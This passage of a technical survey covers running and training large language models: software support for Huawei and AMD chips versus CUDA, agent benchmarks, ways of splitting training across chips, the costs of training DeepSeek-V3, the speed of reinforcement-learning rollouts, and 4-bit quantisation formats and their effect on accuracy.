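Huawei had V4-Pro's new operations ready on launch day. CANN, its software toolkit for Ascend chips, came with an optimisation guide and speed figures. Part of DeepSeek's paid service has run on Huawei chips since launch. Shan and colleagues count CANN and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as the only software stacks that supported the model properly at launch. When DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, only CUDA supported them properly.

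DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, so Huawei's success doesn't show that it could do the same for a model designed without its chips in mind. The evidence on speed is also thin. Shan and colleagues analysed a recording of three decode steps, in which 16 ranks (parallel workers) ran the smaller V4-Flash on the Ascend 950DT. The recording shows careful engineering. Huawei's software keeps the chip's separate cores for matrix multiplication and element-wise work busy at the same time. Some kernels combine computation with data exchange between chips, and a small processor on the device computes how to divide the attention work.

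These details show that the software was well optimised, but not how many tokens per second a customer gets for a given price. Huawei published the time for each decode step, but a step can produce more than one token when the model guesses ahead. The number depends on the text, so users have to work out the speed themselves. Shan and colleagues planned a direct comparison with the H200 and B200. Even without one, the launch matters for a country with limited access to Nvidia's chips, because a leading open-weight model no longer needs CUDA to run there.

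### Is CUDA a lasting barrier?

CUDA includes libraries, debugging tools and software for training across thousands of chips, and companies have built millions of lines of code around it. Commentators often call this Nvidia's "moat". 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Business Insider* article, reports that internal Amazon documents described CUDA as a main obstacle to adoption of Amazon's own AI chips.

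The largest AI companies overcame this barrier some time ago. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3, which they ranked as the two best models of the time, ran mostly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The barrier mainly affects whether companies with fewer engineers can do the same.

AMD executive Andrew Dieckman said that customers hardly mention CUDA any more because they work with serving engines and never touch the layer beneath, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026). But V4-Pro's launch shows a weakness in this argument. Customers could start the same engine on Nvidia's or AMD's chips, yet on AMD's they got only 1 to 2 tokens per second until somebody wrote the kernels.

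Newer kernel languages make that work easier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that TileLang and AI coding agents simplified the development of AI software, and AMD's repairs to V4-Pro relied on both TileLang and Triton. They did not remove the need to tune for each chip. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, will need different kernels even from the MI355X, as Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) explain in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*

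Google has also made it easier to leave CUDA. Its TPUs long worked best with models written for its own tools, while most researchers use PyTorch. On 20 October 2026, Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes as a native way to run PyTorch on TPUs. Developers can run operations one at a time while debugging, then use torch.compile, which passes the captured graph to XLA. Google reports tests on up to 8,000 TPUs and a utilisation of up to 52% in training a small model, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). Some models still need design changes or custom kernels to get the most from the chips, according to EconoTimes's *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

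There is evidence that moving a model to another maker's chips can be worth the effort. In the first outside tests of Google's Ironwood TPU with open-weight models, which SemiAnalysis published in September 2026, the chip delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300.

### What the agent benchmark adds

AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark from August 2026, replays 393 recorded sessions of an AI coding agent. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of the requests contained more than 88,000 tokens. Quilici and colleagues compared AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's chips on several models, and the outcome often depended on the serving engine:

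| Model | AMD with a shared open-source engine | AMD with ATOM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with the B200 on vLLM in performance per dollar until 21 August, then behind | Faster from start to finish than the B200 on vLLM, slower than the B200 on SGLang |
| Kimi K3 | Unusable on long agent sessions in the first week | Better value than a GB300 rack on vLLM when requests take 40–60 seconds |
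| GLM 5.3 | Up to five times less cost-efficient than Nvidia at 150 tokens per second per user | Better value than a GB300 rack on SGLang over part of the range |

At that speed, the gap for GLM 5.3 was so wide that Nvidia would have been cheaper per token even if AMD's chips had been free, because electricity and data-centre space also cost money. The results with ATOM show that much of the gap comes from software. But SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* points out that these results matter less in practice because most AI companies don't want to run ATOM in production.

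How AMD compares with Nvidia can also depend on the length of the text. In June, AMD took the lead on MiniMax M3 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, using ATOM and 4-bit numbers while Nvidia used 8-bit ones. Nvidia was well ahead on AgentX's far longer texts. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's managers for rewarding work on short, single requests.

Nvidia responded to AgentX with preview figures for its next system, Vera Rubin, which it says will produce up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. Those figures compare two generations of Nvidia hardware, so they don't show how hard it is to switch to another maker's chips. Nvidia's changes to vLLM, made with the start-up Inferact, are more relevant. They moved the B200 ahead of AMD on V4 Pro in August, which shows that AMD has to catch up with software that keeps improving.

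The hardest part is now combining techniques. In February 2026, Patel, Quilici and Shan found in *InferenceX v2* that AMD's chips did well with some of the main methods for serving large models but fell behind when three of them ran together: 4-bit numbers, separate chips for prefill and decode, and experts spread over many chips. By July, according to Shan, Nishball and Xie, some combinations worked on AMD, but each new model could still need special fixes. In August, vLLM had no AMD support for splitting one long text across several chips.

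Nvidia's older chips can also lack tuned software, even though they have CUDA. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that the Hopper generation ran Kimi K3 poorly because nobody had written tuned kernels for it. This suggests that Nvidia's advantage comes less from CUDA as a programming language than from the number of engineers who prepare its newest chips for each new model. In 2026 that lead lasted weeks or months for single servers, and it has lasted longer for large systems that combine many techniques.

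AI coding agents could shorten the time it takes to move a model to another maker's chips. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview got the prefill stage of one model running on the MI355X in about three days, work that used to take up to 12 months. The figure comes from a slide that Anthropic showed to investors before its stock-market listing (IT之家, *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战*, 2026). On a smaller scale, SemiAnalysis's benchmark team of two or three engineers used agents to find and fix faults in the serving engines at several launches. Shan, Nishball and Xie say this would have been impossible three to six months earlier.

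Nvidia also uses coding agents to develop CUDA, so agents may speed up Nvidia as well as its rivals. Agents also need chips to test their code on, and one engineer can run dozens of agents at once. Shan, Nishball and Xie estimate that AMD's engineers have less than a tenth of the stable test capacity that Nvidia's have. As code gets easier to write, that shortage becomes a larger part of AMD's disadvantage.

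## Training one model on thousands of chips

A kernel runs on one chip, but no single chip can train a large model. Training takes far more memory than running the finished model, commonly 16 bytes per parameter. The 16-bit weight and its gradient, which the backward pass calculates, take 2 bytes each. The other 12 bytes hold the optimiser state: a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages based on past gradients. At that rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters need 25.6 TB, more than 142 B200s can hold. DeepSeek's own figure was probably lower, because it trained most of the model with an optimiser called Muon, which keeps one average instead of two. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results used in the backward pass.

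Every way of splitting the work across chips forces them to exchange data, and a chip that is waiting for data does no arithmetic.

### Five ways to split the work

| Form of parallelism | What each chip holds | What the chips send each other | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model and a share of the batch | Gradients, once per step | When a chip has too little text to stay busy during the exchange |
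| Sharded data | A share of the training state and a share of the batch | Weights before each layer, gradients after it | When the next layer's weights arrive late |
| Tensor | A slice of each large matrix | Partial results, several times per layer | In every layer, because the next operation needs the sum |
| Pipeline | A block of layers | Results at the boundary between two blocks | At the start and end of each step |
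| Expert | A few of the experts | Tokens, to their experts and back | When the network is slow or one expert gets too many tokens |

In data parallelism, each chip processes different text with its own copy of the model. The chips then average their gradients so that all copies stay the same. For example, a dense model with 8 billion parameters has a training state of 128 GB, which fits in a B300's 279 GB of HBM. The gradients take 16 GB, and with the usual method of averaging, each chip sends about twice that. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chip can send 100 GB per second between racks of GB300s, so the exchange takes 0.32 seconds. At 40% utilisation, a B300 processes about 6,000 tokens in that time, so a batch of 4 million tokens can be split across only about 670 chips before each one spends longer exchanging gradients than computing them. Averaging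 inside each rack first, where the links run at 900 GB per second, raises that limit. So does a larger batch, but beyond some size, extra tokens improve the model less and less.

Data parallelism also stores the same 16 bytes per parameter on every chip. Sharding removes the duplicates. ZeRO-1, a limited form that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, divides only the optimiser state. With 64 chips, this cuts the memory on each chip from 16 bytes per parameter to about 4.2. Full sharding also divides the weights and gradients, leaving a quarter of a byte. Each chip then fetches a layer's weights from the others shortly before using them and discards them afterwards. This happens in both the forward and backward passes, so the chips send about 50% more data than in plain data parallelism. Muon makes sharding harder because it needs the gradient of a whole matrix to update any part of it. DeepSeek's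 report on the new model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes giving each chip whole matrices and balancing the load, which typically took less than 10% extra memory.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Eight chips might each do an eighth of a multiplication, but they have to add up their partial results before the next operation can start. For Llama 3 70B and 4,096 tokens, each chip's arithmetic in one layer's forward pass takes about 1 millisecond at 40% utilisation. The two sums in that layer take another 0.26 milliseconds inside a GB300 rack, but 2.3 milliseconds over the links between racks. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a group of closely connected chips. DeepSeek avoided it altogether when it trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that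 Nvidia had cut the H800's links from 900 to 400 GB per second (counting both directions) to comply with export rules.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, where most of the parameters are in the experts. DeepSeek's V3 has 256 experts per layer, spread over 64 chips with four on each. Each token uses eight experts, so its list of numbers has to travel to the chips that hold them, and the results have to travel back. The network between DeepSeek's eight-chip servers carried 50 GB per second for each chip, while the links inside a server carried 160 GB. DeepSeek therefore designed V3 so that each token used experts on at most four servers. A token crossed the slower network once per server and then spread over the faster links, which halved the worst-case traffic. DeepSeek dropped this restriction in V4.

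Popular experts cause a different delay, because the other chips have to wait for the chip with the most tokens. To even out the load during V3's training, the software added a small correction to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every step, it lowered the correction for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

### Idle time in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism sends little data, which makes it useful across slow links, but it leaves chips idle while the pipeline fills and empties. To limit this, the system cuts each batch into micro-batches and sends them through one after another. Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each micro-batch takes one unit of time per stage. The last stage receives its first micro-batch after p − 1 units and finishes the last one after m + p − 1. Every stage works for m of those units, so the idle fraction is

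$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

NVIDIA's documentation page *DeepSeek V4* gives a layout for training the smaller V4-Flash on 64 chips. It has four pipeline stages and 16-way data parallelism, which divides a batch of 256 texts into 16 per pipeline. With one text per micro-batch, the chips would be idle 3/19 of the time, or 16%, if each held a single block of consecutive layers. The layout instead gives each chip four smaller blocks from different parts of the model, so the first text reaches the last chip about four times as fast. This cuts the idle share to about 4.5%, but the chips have to pass results along four times as often.

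V3's pipeline had 16 stages. Its chips also had to exchange tokens between experts, which took about as long as the calculations themselves. Doing the two in turn would have left the cores idle about half of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's solution, a schedule called DualPipe that feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. Each chip pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, and computes for one while the other's tokens are in transit.

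DualPipe also splits the backward pass in two. The previous stage needs the gradients for a layer's inputs immediately, but the weight gradients can wait, so the chip can calculate them when it would otherwise be idle. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass and half of that time goes to the weight gradients, the formulas in DeepSeek's report give idle time equal to at most 14 forward passes with 16 stages, compared with 45 for a standard schedule.

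Hiding communication in this way takes extra memory and processors. DualPipe keeps two copies of the parameters, which fit in memory because DeepSeek's use of expert parallelism left few parameters on each chip. Up to 20 of the H800's 132 processors also moved data instead of doing arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step at 19.9 seconds, of which the chips spent 2.1 seconds waiting for the pipeline.

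### When chips fail

When one chip fails, the others usually have to stop because they need its results. If each chip fails once every ten years on average, a cluster of 2,048 chips has a failure every 43 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one every 53 minutes.

The standard protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimiser state. After a failure, the system loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. If saving takes c minutes, the system saves every t minutes and failures are M minutes apart, the share of time lost is roughly

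$$\frac{c}{t} + \frac{t}{2M}$$

The share of time lost to saving and redoing work is smallest when the time between saves is the square root of 2cM, where c is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. If saving takes one minute, the run on 2,048 chips should save about every 72 minutes and would lose 2.8% of its time. The run on 100,000 chips should save every 10 minutes and would lose nearly 20%, not counting the time to restart. Very large runs therefore need software that saves in the background and replaces failed chips quickly.

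Some faults don't stop the run. Zhao and colleagues warn of silent data corruption, in which a chip miscalculates or the built-in checks miss a memory error, and the wrong numbers spread through the model unnoticed. DeepSeek wrote kernels for V4 that give bit-for-bit identical results every time. Engineers can then repeat a suspicious step and compare the results, which makes a faulty chip easier to find.

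Training can also go wrong when the hardware works properly. V3 needed no rollbacks, but V4's prediction error sometimes jumped. DeepSeek found that the jumps came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the way the model chose experts seemed to make them worse. When the training software detects a jump, it now returns to a point shortly before it and temporarily uses slightly older weights to choose experts. Training is about 20% slower during these periods. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the remedy works.

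### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

V3 came out in December 2024 and newer models have long overtaken it, but DeepSeek published enough figures to check its training costs. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, pretraining (the main stage, in which the model learns to predict text) took

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

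Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about half as many as Llama 3 70B needed, although V3 has almost ten times as many parameters in total. DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million H800-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds, for pretraining. Each chip therefore averaged about 340 TFLOP/s, roughly 35% of its 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

Zhao and colleagues give a higher figure, 385 TFLOP/s or 39%, because they also count the comparisons between tokens in attention. That brings the total to 250 billion operations per token instead of the 222 billion that 6N gives. Both percentages overstate how close the run came to the chip's limit, because V3 did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is twice as high.

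The well-known figure of $5.6 million comes from multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million covers only the official run and leaves out earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting the data, because it counts only chip time. It doesn't include the development of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models either, one of which produced examples for V3's post-training. It is therefore closer to the cost of repeating the run with a finished recipe than to the cost of developing the model.

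Even that lower cost depended on the software. If the chips had averaged 20% of their 16-bit peak instead of 35%, pretraining alone would have cost about $9.2 million at the same rental price.

### Calculation and communication in one kernel

DualPipe overlaps communication and calculation by running separate kernels side by side. For V4, DeepSeek combined communication and calculation in one kernel called MegaMoE, which handles a whole layer of experts. It sends tokens to their experts, does two rounds of matrix multiplication and returns the results. The kernel divides the experts into small groups called waves. While a chip computes one wave, the tokens for the next arrive and the results of the previous one go back.

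The calculation can hide all of the communication only if it takes at least as long as the communication does. For each token that goes to an expert, V4-Pro does 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the expert's inner width, 3,072. That is 2d, or 6,144, operations per byte. This is the roofline calculation with a network link in place of HBM. At its 8-bit peak of 4.5 PFLOP/s, a B300 would need a link of about 730 GB per second. The links inside a GB300 rack are fast enough, but those between racks run at about a seventh of that speed.

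DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips, comparing it with strong versions that don't use fusion. It measured speed-ups of 1.50 to 1.73 times for general inference and up to 1.96 times for work that needs quick responses, such as generating text for reinforcement learning. These are DeepSeek's own results, and they don't show how much faster V4's pretraining ran. As Sul and colleagues point out, MegaMoE does only the forward pass, in a mix of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers that suits inference.

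Sul and colleagues, from Stanford University and the coding-tool company Cursor, built Mixture-of-Kittens, a similar kernel for training that also covers the backward pass. On 512 GB300 chips, it raised the speed of Cursor's whole training system by 41%, from 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per chip. The earlier system used DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek had released.

With Mixture-of-Kittens, as with MegaMoE, the receiving chip fetches tokens from other chips. If chips instead push tokens to one another, each sender also has to signal that its data have arrived, and in tests these signals took 8–18% of the time for sending tokens out. Fetching requires almost no such signals. Speed also depends on how many tokens the chips process at a time. The best number ranged from 512 to 32,768, depending on the model and batch, and the best setting could be 3.5 times as fast as the worst.

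Sul and colleagues compared their own system with existing specialised systems and with plain PyTorch using Nvidia's standard communication library. In nearly half of the set-ups they tested, plain PyTorch beat all the existing specialised systems. Engineers had built those systems for small servers on slower networks, and the methods did not work well on racks of 72 chips. Communication between chips may matter even more on Nvidia's next hardware, Vera Rubin, because it does 8-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as the GB300 but its links inside a rack are only 1.67 times as fast.

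### Why reinforcement learning needs fast inference

In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training text, whereas pretraining uses text that exists before the run starts. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems, often 8 to 16 times each. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each update changes the model, so the system has to keep generating new attempts. It generates them with the same serving engines used to answer users, and the decode stage of this process leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

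*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025), from Moonshot, measured how long each part took for three models. Generating attempts took 63–87% of the time. The share was highest for Kimi K2, where training took 10% and passing the new weights to the serving engines took 3%. Doubling the speed of generation would make Kimi K2's whole cycle 1.77 times as fast, while doubling the speed of training would make it only 1.05 times as fast.

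Generation takes this long even though it accounts for only roughly a quarter of the arithmetic. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes 6N. If the same chips alternate between the two jobs, as in Qin and colleagues' system, then by Kimi K2's figures an operation takes about 26 times as much chip time in generation as in training.

The share of time spent generating attempts also depends on their length. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements from about 70% to over 90%. In its own tests, generation took 49% of the time with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the share for a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 37% in the first stage of reinforcement learning to 81% in the second, where the model's reasoning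 grew longer. For a model with 30 billion parameters, it rose from 23% to 87%. The second stage used 1,697 chip-hours across both models, about five times as many as continued pretraining and two other kinds of training combined. By contrast, V3's post-training took less than 0.2% of its chip-hours, so V3's budget is a poor guide to the chip-hours needed to train models to reason in this way.

A few very long attempts cause much of the delay. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99% of the attempts finished within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. Most of the chips' capacity went unused in the meantime. DeepSeek's waves also help with small leftover batches like these, because a chip can start on one group of experts before the tokens for the others have arrived.

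Attempts at the same task tend to have similar lengths. Seer, a system by Qin and colleagues, uses this by running one attempt at each task early to estimate how long the others will be. It then starts the longest first, much as FlashAttention-4 does with its tiles. It also splits attempts into pieces that can move to less busy chips. With these and other changes, 256 H800s generated 44–104% more text in the same time.

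Other developers avoid waiting for the last attempt by giving generation and training separate chips that work at the same time, so some of the training text comes from a slightly older version of the model. For Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the model generating text may be at most one version behind the one being trained. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a larger run that allowed a lag of four updates. The run used 512 H200s, half for generation and half for training, and made 1,000 updates in about five days. *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports using the same split on a smaller scale, for reinforcement learning on the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 with 64 GB300 chips. One copy of the model took up all 32 training chips.

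This approach keeps more chips busy, but it can make the final model worse. Qin and colleagues point out that the model learns from text it would no longer generate, and that short attempts dominate the early batches because they finish first. Rounding differences between the serving engine and the training system can add to the mismatch between the training text and what the model would now generate.

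Interruptions can introduce a similar bias. DeepSeek's scheduler may stop any job to make room for a more urgent one, and chips sometimes fail partway through an attempt. Restarting unfinished attempts from the beginning would favor short ones, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the model would gradually learn to write shorter answers. DeepSeek's software therefore records every token as the model writes it. After an interruption, it reloads the saved KV cache, or rebuilds it from the recorded tokens, and continues from the same point.

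## Storing and computing with smaller numbers

Quantisation stores a model's numbers, or calculates with them, in fewer bits. The model then takes up less memory, and the chip has fewer bytes to move and can often do the arithmetic faster. But rounding makes most of the numbers slightly wrong, whereas faster kernels and better training systems leave them almost unchanged.

### How a chip stores a number

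A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent selects a power of 2, and the fraction sets how far the number lies between that power and the next. The number 6, for example, is 1.5 × 2², so its exponent is 2 and its fraction is one half. More exponent bits widen the range, and more fraction bits make the steps between representable numbers smaller.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Step between 1 and 2 |
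|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 1/1,024 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 1/128 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 1/4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 1/8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1/2 |

The steps between neighboring floating-point values double in size at each power of 2. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, gives up precision to cover as wide a range as 32-bit numbers. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

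### Why a block of numbers shares a scale

Without scaling, FP4 would round a weight of 0.02 to zero. The software therefore divides each block of numbers by a scale factor that brings them into FP4's range, and stores the scale alongside them. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, compares the two main ways of doing this. In MXFP4, an open standard, 32 values share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of 2. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 values share an FP8 scale, and the whole matrix has an additional 32-bit scale. Counting the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

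Suppose a block contains four values, 0.3, −0.9, 1.6 and 3.75, and the matrix-wide scale is 1. For NVFP4, the software picks a scale of 3.75 / 6 = 0.625, which turns the largest value into 6. Dividing all four values by 0.625 gives 0.48, −1.44, 2.56 and 6. The nearest FP4 values are 0.5, −1.5, 3 and 6, and multiplying them by 0.625 gives the numbers the model will use. For MXFP4, the scale has to be 1, because the next power of 2 down, 0.5, would turn 3.75 into 7.5, which is too large for FP4.

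| Original block | Format | Scale | Block after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.9, 1.6, 3.75 | NVFP4 | 0.625 | 0.3125, −0.9375, 1.875, 3.75 |
| 0.3, −0.9, 1.6, 3.75 | MXFP4 | 1 | 0.5, −1, 1.5, 4 |
| 0.3, −0.9, 1.6, 30 | NVFP4 | 5 | 0, 0, 2.5, 30 |
| 0.3, −0.9, 1.6, 30 | MXFP4 | 8 | 0, 0, 0, 32 |

NVFP4 is closer for three of the first block's four values. If the largest value had been 3, both formats would have used a scale of 0.5 and given the same result.

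In the last two rows, an outlier of 30 raises the scale so much that most of its neighbours become zero. NVFP4's smaller blocks limit this effect to 15 neighbours instead of 31. Before rounding, training software can also apply a Hadamard transform, which replaces a group of values with sums and differences of those values. This spreads an outlier across the group. If the software transforms both matrices in a multiplication, the two transforms cancel in the product.

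MXFP4 and NVFP4 use the same 4-bit values, so NVIDIA could convert the experts of DeepSeek's V4-Flash from MXFP4 to NVFP4 without further loss. The scales took up twice as many bytes after the conversion, but it could not restore the precision lost in the original rounding.

### What fewer bits save

A trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. The 4-bit formats also store scales, which add 0.03 TB in MXFP4 or 0.06 TB in NVFP4. Smaller weights make decode faster because the chips read proportionally less data for each token. For Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active parameters, they read 64 GB of weights per token at 16 bits, 32 GB at 8 bits, and 17 GB in MXFP4 or 18 GB in NVFP4.

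The arithmetic gets faster only if both inputs to a multiplication use the smaller format. Nvidia's GB200 multiplies 8-bit matrices twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 4-bit matrices four times as fast. On the GB300, 4-bit multiplication is six times as fast as 16-bit. Many 4-bit models have 4-bit weights but 16-bit activations, so the kernel converts the weights back to 16 bits before it multiplies. The smaller weights still speed up decode, where memory bandwidth is the limit, but do little for prefill.

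### Rounding after training or during it

The simplest approach is to round a trained model's weights to the nearest available values. Methods such as AWQ and GPTQ improve on this by running sample text through the model and choosing rounded values that degrade its performance less.

Developers can also let the model adapt to rounding during training. Quantisation-aware training, which makes the finished model more efficient to run, uses rounded weights in the forward pass, while the optimiser keeps and updates precise copies. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) distinguishes this from native low-precision training, which also rounds the inputs to the backward pass's matrix multiplications to make training itself more efficient.

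DeepSeek used several of these methods for V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the base models, which have had only pretraining, are in FP8 throughout, while the chat models use FP4 for the experts and FP8 for everything else. During post-training, the software rounds the experts' 32-bit master weights to MXFP4 and then converts them to FP8 for the calculation. The conversion to FP8 loses no information as long as the scales of the small blocks don't differ too much, because FP8 has two more exponent bits than FP4 and can absorb the differences. DeepSeek could therefore keep its existing FP8 training system.

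When V4 generates text for reinforcement learning, it runs on the real FP4 weights, so the model that DeepSeek trains behaves like the one that users get. V4 also uses FP4 in the part of attention that selects which cache entries to read. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that storing the selection scores in 16 bits instead of 32 doubled the speed of the final selection step, which still found 99.7% of the right entries. In September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* extended FP4 to most of the KV cache, which nearly halved the cache's size. DeepSeek kept the cache for the most recent tokens in FP8 because it was more sensitive to rounding.

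### How well 4-bit training works

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each, in both 16-bit BF16 and 4-bit NVFP4. With the best NVFP4 recipe, the final training loss (the model's prediction error) was just under 1.2% higher than in BF16 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and about 0.8% higher for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Repeated runs differed by about 0.06%, so chance doesn't explain these gaps.

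The recipe kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. The smaller model's training broke down after about 300 billion tokens when every layer was in 4 bits. Gradients also need a different kind of rounding. Ordinary rounding would always turn a gradient of 0.1 into 0, and the model would never learn from it. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. Agrusa and colleagues used a more accurate method that also preserves the average.

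Closing a 1% gap in loss can take many more tokens. In Nvidia's 2025 report, an 8-billion-parameter model's final loss was about 2.5% higher in MXFP4 than in BF16, and 1.5% higher in NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. But the speed of 4-bit arithmetic can make up for extra tokens. If 15% of the matrix arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, the total is up to 2.8 times as fast as in BF16 alone.

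The effect on test scores is smaller. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in NVFP4 (4-bit) and once in FP8 (8-bit). The 4-bit version's loss ended slightly more than 1.5% higher, but it scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version. On coding it scored 56.7%, compared with 59.5%, a gap Nvidia suspects was partly noise.

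Nvidia has since used NVFP4 to train much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes branching off from the main run at three points and continuing in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The loss gap between the two formats averaged less than 0.4%, though short branches can only approximate a full BF16 run. Switching to BF16 did not fix a breakdown in the model's training, so 4-bit rounding was probably not its only cause. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia tested a switch to 8 bits late in training. The loss improved but the test scores did not, so Nvidia kept 4 bits for the final model.

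In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at AMD report a gap of 0.2% for MXFP4. Some weights near the midpoint between two FP4 values kept flipping from one to the other, and fixing this cut the extra training steps needed to reach a target loss from 20% to 5%. However, the runs covered only about 2 billion tokens, and Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion.

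### Accuracy of quantised models

Models lose little accuracy at 8 bits. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the FP8 version of a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 89.6% on seven tests, compared with 89.5% for the BF16 version. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 percentage points.

Large models also lose little accuracy at 4 bits. When Nvidia rounded DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 to NVFP4 without retraining, the model lost 1.2 points on one maths test, 0.5 or less on two other tests and nothing on a fourth. A small model can lose more. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.8 points on school maths problems in NVFP4 but only 1.3 on general knowledge, so testing knowledge alone would have missed most of the loss.

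Agents work through long chains of steps, in which small errors could add up. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that one of Nvidia's newer models scored 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a software-repair test, in both BF16 and NVFP4. The model's score fell from 24.4% in BF16 to 22.1% in NVFP4 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, but rose by 1.9 points on GDPval, a test of office tasks.

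### Long texts

Quantization has lowered models' scores more on long texts, at least in older models. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens in some tests. 8-bit methods lowered the average score across all tasks by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and 4-bit methods lowered it by 1.8 to 6.9. With the worst method, BNB-nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on finding facts in long multilingual texts, but Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6. The 4-bit losses grew with the length of the text and were often larger in languages other than English.

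The newer Nemotron model lost only 0.7 points on a retrieval test with 1 million tokens, so a large loss is not inevitable. The two results differ in model, format and task, so they don't show which of these explains the smaller loss.

Developers can also quantise the KV cache, which takes up much of the memory when texts are long. In *UltraQuant* (2026), a 4-bit cache lowered MiniMax M2.5's score on one long-text test by 7 points, while all other results, across several models, stayed within 2 points of BF16. *OSCAR* (2026) goes down to 2 bits. MiniMax M2.7 still found every hidden fact in texts of 128,000 tokens, but GLM-5.2's reasoning on hard science questions became 1.69 times as long, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 28%. Longer reasoning offsets part of the saving, and developers can miss it if they test only accuracy.

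### Refusal of harmful requests

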